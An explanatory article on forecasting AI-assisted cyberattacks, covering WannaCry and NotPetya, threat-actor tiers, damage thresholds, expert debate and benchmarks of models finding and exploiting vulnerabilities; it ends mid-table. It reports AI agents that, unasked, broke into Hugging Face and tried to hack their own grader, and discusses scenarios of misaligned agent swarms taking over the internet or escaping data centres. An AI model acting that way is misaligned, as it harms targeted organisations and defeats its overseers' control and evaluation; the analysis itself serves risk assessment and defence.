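# The risk of large-scale AI-assisted cyberattacks and how forecasters estimate it

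## What a large-scale cyberattack is

An AI-assisted cyberattack is an attack on computer systems by people who use artificial intelligence for part or most of the work. It is large-scale if it, or the campaign it belongs to, does at least about $1 billion of damage. Attacks of that size happened before AI was useful to attackers. In May and June 2017, two malicious programs, WannaCry and NotPetya, disrupted hospitals, shipping terminals and companies around the world. Their makers relied on attack code written by specialists at a US intelligence agency.

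AI models can now do some of that specialist work. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a notice dated September 1, 2026, the company's Astra model, given suitable tools and access, can discover flaws that nobody knew about in many well-defended systems and work out how to attack through them, all without step-by-step human direction. Governments, AI companies and security experts disagree about how soon this could lead to an attack costing billions, and forecasters have begun making numerical estimates. These estimates use terms from computer security and forecasting, and they rely to a surprising degree on what happened in those two months of 2017.

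### Flaws, exploits and worms

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that an attacker can use. An exploit is code that takes advantage of one or more vulnerabilities. Finding a vulnerability and writing an exploit for it require different skills. Attackers often chain several exploits together, using one to get into a machine and another to gain more control over it. Once the maker of the software learns of a vulnerability, it usually releases a patch, an update that removes the flaw. A patch protects only those who install it, and many people take weeks or months to do so. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the maker does not yet know about, so no patch exists.

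Exploits vary greatly in power. Some work only for an attacker who already has an account on the target machine. Halstead and Righetti, of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), coined the term "elite exploit" for the most powerful kind in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (2026). An elite exploit works on more than 10 million systems and needs no action by the victim, not even opening an email. It lets the attacker run any code on the machine remotely, with administrator privileges or higher.

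An exploit only gets attackers into a system. In a typical intrusion, the attackers first study the target, which is called reconnaissance. They then enter with an exploit or by phishing (tricking someone with a fraudulent message). Once inside, they raise their privileges and move from the first machine to others on the same network. The harm usually comes late, when they copy data out or set off the payload, the component that produces the effect they want. In ransomware, the payload encrypts the victim's files, and the attackers demand money to unlock them.

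People steer a targeted attack through most of these stages. A worm is malicious software that spreads from computer to computer by itself, so a single release can reach hundreds of thousands of machines. Many early worms travelled by email and still needed someone to open an attachment, but a worm with an elite exploit spreads without human action. Worms have so far followed fixed instructions, though in 2026 Scientific American reported on a laboratory prototype that uses AI and does not depend on a single weakness. The prototype was confined to an isolated virtual environment.

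Large attacks can also involve sabotage or espionage. Russian hackers have attacked Ukraine's power grid, and in 2015 China stole security-clearance data on millions of Americans from the US Office of Personnel Management, a harm that is hard to measure in dollars. Halstead and Righetti studied worms that encrypt, wipe or corrupt data because such worms have plausibly been the costliest cyberattacks ever and seem to require fewer rare skills than espionage or sabotage of infrastructure.

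### WannaCry and NotPetya

By 2012 at the latest, analysts at the US National Security Agency (NSA) had found a flaw in an old Windows file-sharing protocol and written an exploit for it, EternalBlue. The work took nearly a year, according to press reports cited by Halstead and Righetti. An attacker using EternalBlue needed no password and no click from the victim, and gained the highest level of control that Windows allows. About 400 million machines were vulnerable. The NSA used the exploit for surveillance and counterterrorism for at least five years.

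At some point a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers stole the EternalBlue exploit along with other NSA tools. Early in 2017 the NSA warned Microsoft, which released a patch on March 14. The Shadow Brokers published the exploit on April 14.

WannaCry appeared four weeks later, on Friday, May 12. It was ransomware that spread as a worm. Each infected machine searched its own network and random internet addresses for other machines with the same flaw and infected them. The United States has since indicted three North Koreans for making it. The British National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017) reports that WannaCry hit more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, while a Reuters report in Fortune's *The Wannacry Cyber Attack Puts NSA Hacking Back Into Focus* (2017) gives at least 150 countries.

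In England the attack disrupted at least 80 of the 236 trusts that run National Health Service (NHS) care. Of these, 34 were locked out of devices, and most of the rest had shut down email and other systems as a precaution. Hospitals in five areas sent emergency patients elsewhere, and the NHS cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments. The attack did not require a zero-day, because a patch was already available. The NHS's IT body had sent alerts in March and April telling organisations to install it, and most of the infected machines ran a version of Windows that Microsoft still supported.

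Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, stopped the attack by accident. He ran a sample of the worm, saw it query an unregistered web address, and registered the address, as he routinely did to track infections. He recounted the next day in MalwareTech's *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (2017) that he had not known at the time that WannaCry was written to exit whenever that address responded. About seven hours after the attack began, new infections stopped encrypting files. Hutchins doubts that the attackers intended the check as an off switch. He thinks it was a botched attempt to evade analysis, because some test environments respond for all addresses, even unregistered ones. He also warned that the attackers could remove the check and try again.

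NotPetya followed on June 27. Russian hackers had been working on it since December 2016. US prosecutors later charged six officers of the GRU, Russian military intelligence, over this and other attacks, but the charges remain allegations. The attackers got in by compromising M.E.Doc, an accounting program that 80% of firms in Ukraine used. NotPetya then spread within networks but not between them, which should have kept most of the damage in Ukraine, but multinational companies had offices there that were connected to the rest of the company. Microsoft's patch, by then more than three months old, was not enough to keep the worm out. On machines without the patch, it used EternalBlue and a second leaked NSA exploit. It reached patched machines by collecting passwords from the memory of infected computers and logging in with them. It displayed a ransom demand, but paying could not have recovered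 the data.

The NotPetya worm spread to dozens of companies with no part in the conflict, and its victims included many Russian firms. The Maritime Executive's *Six Russian GRU Agents Indicted in Connection With NotPetya Attack* describes prolonged shutdowns at the shipping group Maersk. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment* reports that Heritage Valley, a hospital system in Pennsylvania, lost its cardiology, radiology and surgery systems for about a week.

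Halstead and Righetti estimate that WannaCry caused about $1 billion in damage and NotPetya $10 billion. They treat the episode as a natural experiment. The researcher Tom Johansmeyer's dataset of major worm attacks, which runs to 2023, includes only these two after 2008, and both came within eleven weeks of the Shadow Brokers' leak. Halstead and Righetti argue that such attacks had been rare mainly because elite exploits were scarce. If they are right, an AI model that wrote elite exploits for anyone who asked would have a similar effect to the April 2017 leak, quite possibly without a patch already available. Two cases are weak evidence for this, though. Anyone could download EternalBlue, but two states turned it into these destructive worms, so building a worm from the exploit was probably not easy either.

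### Who the attackers are

Whether a shortage of exploits matters depends on the attacker. Halstead and Righetti sort attackers into five threat-actor levels, TA1 to TA5, by the hardest operation each can carry out. The descriptions of those operations come from Nevo and colleagues at RAND, a US research institute. The numbers of actors are rough estimates from GovAI's own small survey.

| Level | Typical actors | People in one operation | Time and budget | Estimated number of actors |
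|---|---|---|---|---|
| TA1 | Hobbyist hackers | 1, with limited professional expertise | Several days, up to $1,000 | About 1 million |
| TA2 | Individual professional hackers | 1, broadly capable | Several weeks, up to $10,000 | 10,000–100,000 |
| TA3 | Well-known criminal groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations, industrial spies | 10 experienced professionals | Several months, up to $1 million | 100–1,000 |
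| TA4 | Some leading cyber states, such as North Korea and Iran | 100, from a variety of professions | A year, up to $10 million | 10–50 |
| TA5 | The most capable states, such as the US, China and Russia | 1,000, some years ahead of public knowledge | Years, up to $1 billion | About 5 |

Each state counts as a single actor, however many hacking teams it runs. The level describes the most an actor could do, which may be far more than a given attack required. WannaCry came from a TA4 actor and NotPetya from a TA5 actor, but neither operation used the state's full capabilities.

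The last column explains much of the worry about AI. Uplift is how much AI adds to what an attacker can already do with existing tools. If AI gave TA2 actors TA4's ability to write elite exploits, the number of actors with that ability would rise from a few dozen to tens of thousands. Some of those newcomers would probably use it. Before 2005, individuals with modest skills released many worms, including ILOVEYOU, which infected about 50 million systems in 2000. Halstead and Righetti attribute the end of that period to better email filtering and regular patching, and see no sign that hobbyists lost interest in releasing worms.

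### How large is "large"

Lawmakers, companies and forecasters have set very different thresholds for what counts as a large attack. California's legislators set theirs in SB 53, the first US law on the safety of frontier AI (the most capable models), which took effect in January 2026, as the law firm Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) explains. GovAI set one for its survey questions, and the forecasting team Sentinel set one for its own forecast. OpenAI set a much higher one in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the policy it uses to decide which capabilities need special safeguards.

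| Threshold | Who set it | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| More than $1 billion, or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured | California, SB 53 | Legal definition of a "catastrophic risk" from a frontier model |
| $10 billion or more | GovAI | Survey question about at least one data-damaging worm attack in 2026 |
| $15 billion | Sentinel | Forecast of a large attack |
| "Hundreds of billions of dollars", or thousands of people killed or gravely injured | OpenAI | Definition of the "severe harm" that the framework is meant to prevent |

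Halstead and Righetti give OpenAI's figure as more than $100 billion, a hundred times California's. They estimate that NotPetya caused $10 billion in damage, which would exceed California's threshold, equal GovAI's and fall short of the other two. A probability therefore means very little without its threshold. Two forecasters could agree on every fact and still give very different percentages because one was asked about $1 billion in damage and the other about $100 billion.

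The sums also measure different things. GovAI's figure covers economic damage in general, including lost revenue and repair costs. California's covers property damage or loss in a single incident, according to a California State Assembly analysis, and only for certain kinds of incident. *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*, in AI Safety Newsletter, describes the relevant kind as an autonomous cyberattack, so an attack that people direct with AI's help might not qualify, however much damage it caused. OpenAI's wording comes from the April 2025 version (version 2) of its framework and may change, because the company was rewriting the document in August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

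### Probability and expected damage

Once the threshold and period are fixed, a forecaster can give the probability that at least one attack of that size happens in that time. A common starting point is the base rate, meaning how often such attacks have happened before, which depends heavily on what one counts. Johansmeyer's data contain 17 major worm attacks between 1998 and 2023, or about two every three years, but since 2009 there have been two in fifteen years. A forecaster will start from the lower rate if they think better security has ended the era of frequent worm attacks for good, but not if they expect AI to bring it back.

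When many people answer the same question, researchers usually report the median, which is the middle answer when the answers are sorted by size. If five forecasters say 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 60%, the median is 5%, while the average is nearly 16% because the 60% answer raises it. Forecasters express their uncertainty with intervals. A 90% interval is a range that the forecaster thinks has a 90% chance of containing the true value. Intervals for cyberattacks tend to be wide, and Halstead and Righetti ask readers to treat their results as order-of-magnitude estimates.

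Expected damage is the chance of an attack multiplied by the damage it would cause. If an attack that would cost $10 billion has a 20% chance of happening in a given year, the expected damage is 0.2 × $10 billion = $2 billion. Over many such years, about one year in five would bring a $10 billion loss and the rest would bring none. A 2% chance of losing $100 billion has the same expected damage, although a government or an insurer might prepare for it differently.

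The same arithmetic separates the risk that AI adds from the existing risk. Suppose the $2 billion is the baseline risk, the expected damage without further AI progress, and a new model raises the chance of the attack from 20% to 50%. Expected damage rises to $5 billion, and the $3 billion increase is the marginal risk. A company deciding whether to release the model needs the marginal figure most, because its decision doesn't change the baseline.

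## Three views of how great the danger is

Few people in this debate deny that AI makes cyberattacks faster and cheaper. When Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, asked security experts about a worst-case scenario, they disagreed about the scenario but agreed on this point. They disagree about how large the change is and how soon it will matter.

By the autumn of 2026, three positions had emerged. Western cyber agencies and the leading AI companies warned of a steep rise in danger within months, and the head of one of those companies thought the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars. Many security professionals replied that AI speeds up familiar attacks, which known controls can contain. The third position, often held by the same people as the first, was that the danger would pass because AI would eventually help defenders more than attackers.

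### A very large attack may be months away

The warning with the most official weight is *The AI shift in cyber risk*, issued on June 22, 2026 by the heads of the Five Eyes cyber security agencies (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). They expect the most capable AI models to exceed what industry anticipates and to transform both attack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote. Infosecurity Magazine's *Five Eyes Group Issues Urgent Call to Tackle Frontier AI Threats* quotes their reasons, which are that AI lowers the barriers for attackers and shortens the time between discovering a vulnerability and exploiting it.

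The agencies expect advanced hacking capabilities to be broadly available within the year, despite AI companies' efforts to withhold them, according to CyberScoop's *Five Eyes alliance say advanced AI hacking models months away*. Their advice also echoes a concern that hostile states (China, Russia, Iran and North Korea) may rapidly catch up with American models, according to Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026). Broad availability would make the many small actors at the bottom of the threat-actor scale more capable, and the few at the top would also grow stronger if these states caught up.

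Easier tools have increased the number of low-skilled attackers before. In 1998 seven members of the hacker group L0pht told a US Senate committee that they could take down the internet in 30 minutes. Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026) treats the claim as partly real and partly bravado. The L0pht hackers needed skill, but the "script kiddies" who used other people's hacking tools needed very little, and the number of potential attackers grew as the tools spread. If AI continues that trend, the ability to attack will depend less on understanding how computers work.

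On August 27 OpenAI published an open letter, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, supported by more than 100 organisations, including its rivals Anthropic and Google. The signatories expect AI-enabled attacks to become "far more widespread and sophisticated" in the coming months, and they name hospitals, water treatment plants and the infrastructure of the internet as at risk. They attribute the danger as much to existing security weaknesses as to AI. Old bugs, excessive permissions, weak authentication and unpatched software have accumulated for years, and security teams at critical services have lacked the money and staff to deal with them. The signatories argue that stronger models will let more attackers find these weaknesses.

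Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reported the letter as a warning that only months remained to prepare. The signatories wrote of a "limited window" without giving its length, and they gave no numerical estimate of the probability or cost of an attack.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, did give numbers. In an essay of September 12, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that two developments had convinced him that AI companies must slow down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. The second was an incident at OpenAI, in which a group of agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) worked together to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had asked the agents to attack the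 targets they chose. They also tried to hack into the program that graded their performance.

Amodei grants that the incident hurt no one and cost little. But he argues that a more capable swarm that was equally misaligned, meaning equally prone to pursue aims its developers did not intend, could have been catastrophic. Because capabilities are rising so fast, he worries that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over "the entire internet" with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers under common control. He puts the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars, at least twenty times the estimate for NotPetya.

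Amodei's warning covers March to September 2027. He estimates when agents could be able to do such a thing, but gives no probability that it will happen. His scenario also differs from an AI-assisted cyberattack, because no person directs the swarm. Still, if agents could build a botnet of that size when nobody wanted one, a criminal or a government could presumably tell them to build it. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, joined the call for slower development.

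Some security executives think a less sweeping version of the danger is already here. Rahul Madduluri, of the security company Doppel, told Sabin that persistent swarms could do many billions of dollars of damage today by compromising just a few widely used software providers. NotPetya's makers did roughly this with one Ukrainian accounting program. Jack Nelson, of the software company Ivanti, said that thousands of agents making "good enough" decisions at machine speed could cause serious disruption without being especially clever. Some evidence supports these views. Google and Anthropic have described state-backed and criminal hackers who automate attacks with groups of agents, and researchers at the firm Calif used AI to help build a worm that could take over WeChat accounts and spread to the victims' contacts without a click.

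### AI speeds up familiar attacks, and known controls can hold them

Many network defenders thought Amodei's scenario skipped the difficult part. Ciaran Martin, the former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called it "not a credible warning" in a newsletter. Martin objected that Amodei had not explained how the swarm would exploit so many systems, how the botnet would persist, or how it would escape law enforcement (Johnson, 2026, *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*). Numa Dhamani, of the security company iVerify, similarly told Sabin that the internet consists of many separate networks running different technologies, so it is unclear what taking it over would mean in practice.

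The cost of running a swarm is another obstacle. An ordinary botnet costs its owner little, because the hijacked devices do the work. Rob T. Lee, then of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, pointed out to Sabin that an AI swarm also needs a model and the computing power to run it, which he called "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". The provider of a commercial model can watch for the activity and cut it off. Nobody can cut off attackers who use an open-weight model, but they must pay for the computing themselves.

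Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over safety concerns, told CBS News that people could not unplug a deployed frontier model because it would copy itself to thousands of other computers. Matt Tait, a former specialist at the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, replied that Anthropic's most capable models run only on what are in effect supercomputers, which are almost all in data centres. Johnson reports that Tait put the chance of such a model escaping and running in the wild at zero.

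Tait's argument is a good answer to Coxon, but it doesn't rule out a botnet whose hijacked machines take orders from a model in a data centre. Lee's leash is the relevant defence against that, but it works only if someone pulls it in time. OpenAI's agents were running in the company's own test when they attacked Hugging Face, and OpenAI later said it could have reacted sooner to prevent the hack, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026). The computing bill would deter a hobbyist with $1,000 far more than a state.

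Sabin notes that the test was unusual because OpenAI had switched off the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous activity. The incident is therefore a poor guide to how a released product behaves, but a better one to what criminals might get from a model without safeguards. Anthropic has seen attackers move to open models after its safeguards stopped them.

Sceptics also argue that defenders already know what to do. Matt Hartman, a former senior official at the US cyber defence agency CISA, told Johnson that companies can monitor what agents do, restrict their permissions and detect unusual behaviour. Hartman admits that such controls reduce capability and speed somewhat, but regards that as a familiar trade-off in security.

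*AI in the Breach*, by the industrial security company Dragos, examines an intrusion at a Mexican water utility in which the attacker used AI. Dragos concludes that AI can quickly apply known attack techniques to exposed systems, such as those with default passwords. It also warns that prevention alone will become less effective as models improve. Firewalls and patches remain necessary, but operators also need to be able to detect intruders who get past them.

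Robert M. Lee, the chief executive of Dragos (not Rob T. Lee, who joined the company in November; Dragos, 2026), argues for monitoring in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first* (2026). Lee worries most about attackers who are already active, including one group that spent months mapping the systems that control US infrastructure and another that struck renewable energy systems in Poland in December 2025. Lee still thinks that "defense is doable". In Dragos's data, industrial organisations with comprehensive monitoring detected and contained ransomware in five days on average, against 42 days across the industry. Monitoring may not explain the whole gap, since organisations that pay for good monitoring probably do other things well too.

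*AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) describes a laboratory test in which the consulting firm Booz Allen gave AI agents eight scenarios in an isolated industrial network. The agents met every objective. Starting from a breach at the network's edge, they reached the industrial controls in just over 16 minutes. That is far less than five days, but the two figures measure different things, and a laboratory is not a working plant. Still, if real attacks approach that speed, familiar security controls will have to work much faster than they do now, even if the attackers' methods stay the same.

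On this view, the coming year should bring more intrusions, mostly at organisations with weak passwords, old software and nobody watching the network. Well-run organisations should be able to contain most of the intrusions they face.

### Does talk of the worst case distract from present harm?

Some sceptics think the warnings themselves do harm. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade, of the security company SentinelOne, takes the recent incidents seriously but told Johnson that people were using cybersecurity "essentially as an excuse for these AI doomer arguments". He thinks businesses and the volunteers who maintain open-source software should be hardening their systems, that policymakers should be discussing new solutions, and that arguing from "AI can hack everything" to "AI will kill us all" helps none of them.

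In 2025, before the Hugging Face incident, the British defence think tank RUSI had already argued in *AI and Cyber* that exaggerated fears could lead to misguided policy and even needless escalation between states. RUSI believes talk of cyber war had done so before. A dispute in June 2026 gave some support to this worry. The US government had placed export-control restrictions on two Anthropic models, and the company took the models offline to comply. UNB reported that executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions, saying that other leading and open-source systems offered similar functions. If they were right, the restrictions deprived defenders of a tool while attackers could still use alternatives.

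Those who warn of the worst case can reply that preparing for it is largely the same work as reducing present harm. The open letter's signatories ask organisations to fix their most dangerous weaknesses, tighten access and replace systems that they cannot secure. Guerrero-Saade would probably agree with much of that list. Amodei adds that the limited damage from past incidents is not reassuring, because the abilities behind them are growing, and that safety research needs time before the dangerous models arrive.

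This is a better defense of the letter and the Five Eyes statement than of Amodei. His main remedy is slower AI development, which would give a water utility more time but would not change its default passwords. He also presented cyber risk in an earlier essay as the first of several dangers, with biological risks and AI autonomy to follow. Even someone who agrees with that wider argument can see why network defenders feel that their subject is being used to support it.

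### A dangerous period that will end

Alongside their warning, the open letter's signatories write that AI is already giving defenders new ways to fix weaknesses that have built up over years. They say a quick response could turn this "defenders' window" into lasting improvements. The Five Eyes agencies also expect AI to improve defence over time.

The reasoning is that software makers have an advantage over attackers because they can search their own code before anyone else has a copy, and a flaw removed before release never needs a patch. Suppose a new program contains 200 exploitable flaws and the best AI model can find 180 of them. If the maker runs the model first and fixes what it finds, an attacker with the same model has at most 20 flaws left to look for, most of them hard to find with that model. Better models will find some of the rest, but the maker can use those too. Over many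 releases, exploitable flaws should become scarce.

The same arithmetic is much less favorable for software already in use, because the 180 flaws are already on customers' machines. An attacker can exploit each one until the software's maker has written a patch and the customer has installed it. By this argument, attacks should rise while old software remains in service, then decline. The decline also depends on programmers, or the AI systems that now write code for them, not adding new flaws faster than the makers remove them.

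Microsoft faced a small version of the difficult period in the spring of 2026. Anthropic had given it early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found serious flaws in every major operating system and browser. Techdirt reports that in April alone the model found 90 "critical" and 141 "important" bugs in SharePoint, Microsoft's collaboration software, faster than engineers could fix them. A manager told staff to assume that the rest of the world would have caught up by May 31, which left about two weeks of Microsoft's head start.

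The other condition is that defenders have access to the AI models. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives selected defenders a head start. Steffenson, of the Idaho National Laboratory, describes it as an emergency coalition of technology and security firms. Hospitals and water utilities are less likely to be in such a coalition, so the open letter's signatories want AI companies to provide model access, money and practical help to the operators of essential services. Even with that help, some industrial equipment cannot be patched without interrupting the service it provides, so the dangerous period could last as long as the equipment does.

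There is reason to expect AI to become very good at both cyberattack and defense. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) explains that digital systems produce useful training data through normal operation, experiments and contests between AI systems. This data helps whoever trains and uses the models, so its availability doesn't show whether attackers or defenders will gain more, or when. A defender could consistently feel confident about 2035 and still be frightened about 2027.

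### Who has a commercial interest

Nearly everyone in the dispute has a financial stake in it. In their letter, OpenAI and Anthropic urge defenders to use models that the two companies sell. The other signatories include security vendors such as CrowdStrike, banks, and insurers, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Anthropic and 100-plus firms warn AI attacks are about to explode* (2026). The vendors gain when customers spend more on security, while banks and insurers would have to pay for some of the losses from attacks.

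Amodei's call to slow down is only partly against his own interest, since he argues that coordinated pacing would let AI companies do safety work without giving up commercial advantage. He acknowledges that critics have accused him of hype and of seeking rules that favour his company. Anthropic has committed on its own to admitting outside evaluators, which is stronger evidence of sincerity than a warning because it requires more of the company.

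Sceptics such as SentinelOne, iVerify and Dragos also sell the kinds of protection that they consider effective. Dragos, for example, sells the kind of monitoring that Lee advises installing. It also works with AI companies and tested its own platform through Project Glasswing, according to its webinar *Frontier AI in OT Defense* (2026). In *Securing the Frontier*, an analysis written for the security vendor Claroty, Megan Stifel of the nonprofit Institute for Security and Technology urges people to prepare and not to panic. Because vendors support every view, commercial interest is a reason to check each claim but a poor way of choosing between the views.

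### Four questions that divide the views

A large AI-assisted attack requires a capable model, someone willing to use it, a target whose failure would do great damage, and defenders who are too slow to stop it. Anyone who expects one of these to be missing can accept the other three and still think such an attack unlikely, so many sceptics can accept impressive test results without changing their minds. The disagreement is about whether each of the four conditions will be met, which is a question of fact.

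1. Capability: how much of the skill, time and money behind a serious attack can AI replace? The Five Eyes agencies expect a transformation within months. The sceptics see faster versions of known techniques, and would have more reason to worry if people with little training began producing elite exploits.

2. Use: are attackers turning that capability into more harm? Criminals and states already use AI agents, but an attacker who makes a good living from stolen passwords may have little need for anything better. Computing costs and the safeguards on commercial models also matter here, as does the quality of the open-weight models that attackers can use instead.

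3. Damage: how much could a single attack or campaign cost? Dhamani's point about the internet's variety suggests a limit, while Madduluri's point about shared software suppliers suggests that the limit could be high. An attack could fall far short of taking over the internet and still cost more than NotPetya.

4. Speed of defence: can defenders find, fix and contain problems before attackers exploit them? Those who think the danger will pass need the answer to become yes for most of the world's important systems, including the hospitals and water utilities that are usually the last to install a patch.

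## How far AI lowers the skill, time and money an attack needs

AI models had become good at finding vulnerabilities by early 2026. They improved sharply at writing exploits that spring, and by the summer several could take over a small, undefended simulated network from start to finish. Nearly all the tests measured what a model does alone, so there is much less evidence on how much more a hobbyist or a criminal group can do with a model's help.

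### Finding vulnerabilities

*Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to search the Firefox browser for new flaws. The researchers chose Firefox because it is one of the most thoroughly tested open-source programs, and they used the current version so that the flaws could not have been in the model's training data. The model reported its first flaw after twenty minutes and found 22 vulnerabilities in two weeks. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them as high severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity vulnerabilities it fixed in 2025.

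In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe a simple procedure for finding vulnerabilities with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. They put a program and its source code on an isolated machine and tell the model, in about a paragraph, to find a vulnerability. The model scores each file from 1 to 5 for how likely it is to contain a vulnerability. Many copies then work through the files in parallel, starting with the highest scores. Another copy reviews the reports and discards the trivial ones.

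About a thousand runs of an AI model on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost less than $20,000 and found several dozen flaws, including a 27-year-old one that lets an attacker crash machines remotely. The run that found that flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would find it, so an attacker would have to budget for the whole search. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg, a video library that nearly every major video service uses, cost roughly $10,000 and found a flaw that human reviewers and automated tools had missed for 16 years. The model's reports were mostly sound. Professional reviewers who checked 198 of them gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of cases.

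It is less clear whether Mythos Preview finds more vulnerabilities than earlier models would have for the same money. The research group Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) looks at 21 organisations that used the model to check their own software. In May 2026 their count of serious vulnerabilities was 262% above its 2025 level. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for the work, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on that budget. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited code library, had reportedly already used several AI scanners. Mythos Preview then found one minor vulnerability in curl and raised four false alarms.

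Finding flaws was therefore probably already cheap before Mythos Preview, but at the start of 2026 attackers lacked a cheap way to turn a flaw into a working attack.

### Writing exploits

Opus 4.6 was poor at exploiting software flaws. Ben Asher and colleagues gave it the Firefox flaws they had reported and asked for an attack that could read and write a file on the target computer. It succeeded twice in several hundred runs, which cost about $4,000 in total. They concluded that finding a flaw cost roughly a tenth as much as exploiting one.

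Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, which produced 181 working exploits, compared with 2 for Opus 4.6, and gained partial control in 29 more attempts. The improvement is large, but these counts overstate it. *Firefox 147*, a public description of the benchmark, explains that it starts from 50 categories of crashes. Without the two easiest flaws, Mythos Preview gains full control in only 4.4% of attempts, so most of the 181 exploits probably used those two flaws. That rate is still well above Opus 4.6's with the easy flaws included.

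Both models also attacked a test version of the browser without its sandbox, the barrier that keeps malicious code on a web page away from the rest of the computer. On an ordinary copy of Firefox, these exploits would have needed a second exploit to escape the sandbox. Mythos Preview can sometimes write the second exploit too. In separate work, it chained four vulnerabilities into a browser exploit that escaped two layers of sandboxing. Anthropic's researchers also worked with the model to build a web page that gave an attacker deep control of any visitor's operating system.

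An attacker doesn't always need a new flaw, as WannaCry showed. A patch reveals the flaw it repairs, because anyone can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed. Security specialists use the term N-day for a vulnerability that is public but that many users haven't yet patched. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, tested Anthropic's models on 21 such flaws in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, all from January and February 2026. They gave each model what an attacker would have on the day of the patch: both versions of the compiled program, a reconstruction of its code, a list of the differences and Microsoft's short public notice. Each model worked on a live Windows machine from an ordinary user's account, with no internet access.

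Mythos Preview crashed the machine through 18 of the 21 flaws within six hours, for about $2,200. A crash shows that the model has found the flaw and can trigger it, but it gives an attacker no control. For eight flaws, the model wrote a full exploit that gave the ordinary user complete control of the machine, at a total cost of $15,700. With their safeguards switched off, three of Anthropic's publicly available models crashed the machine through 13 to 15 of the flaws but wrote no full exploit. On 18 Firefox patches, again without the full browser's protections, Mythos Preview wrote eight exploits in roughly 12 hours, while Opus 4.8 wrote two. Human attackers have usually been much slower. Xiao and colleagues cite a 2020 analysis by the security firm Mandiant, in which 16 of 25 vulnerabilities took a month or more to exploit.

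None of the eight Windows exploits comes close to EternalBlue, because each requires an account on the target machine. In FreeBSD, a less common operating system, Mythos Preview found a 17-year-old flaw in the file-sharing service and, within several hours and without human help, wrote an exploit that gives anyone on the internet full control of the server. This exploit has most of the properties of an elite one and probably lacks only the reach, since FreeBSD file servers are far rarer than Windows machines. The model was less successful against Linux, which runs much of the internet. It found many kernel flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely, but after several thousand scans it had not exploited any of them remotely. It did write nearly a dozen exploits for attackers who already had an account.

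Other tests support the finding that AI's ability to write exploits jumped in April. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of them about exploit writing, into one index. It found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months.

Later models have gone further. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 equals or beats Mythos 5, which was modestly better than Mythos Preview, across the company's cyber tests. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's model of that name, released in September, scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web-page code. It scored only 39% on a new version built from flaws of the previous three months. Part of the gap may come from the model remembering older flaws. Carlini and colleagues saw Mythos Preview refer to published walkthroughs when it attacked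 some older Linux flaws. The newer flaws may also be harder or impossible to exploit. Astra scored 42.4% on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 flaws, but according to Epoch AI only 60–70% of those flaws are thought to allow a full exploit, so 100% is probably unattainable.

### Running a whole intrusion

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called The Last Ones to test what models can do after the first break-in. It has about 20 machines, and taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network and may use up to 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write).

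AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps of The Last Ones, one of AISI's test networks, which it did in three of ten runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon completed it in two of ten runs, according to Digital Today. In May a newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten, Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. That version was also the first to complete AISI's other network, Cooling Tower, which simulates industrial controls, and succeeded in three of ten runs. AISI has since tested two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, on The Last Ones.

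| Model | Date | Weights | Runs completed | Average steps out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Closed | 0 of 10 | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Closed | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | Closed | 2 of 10 | Not given |
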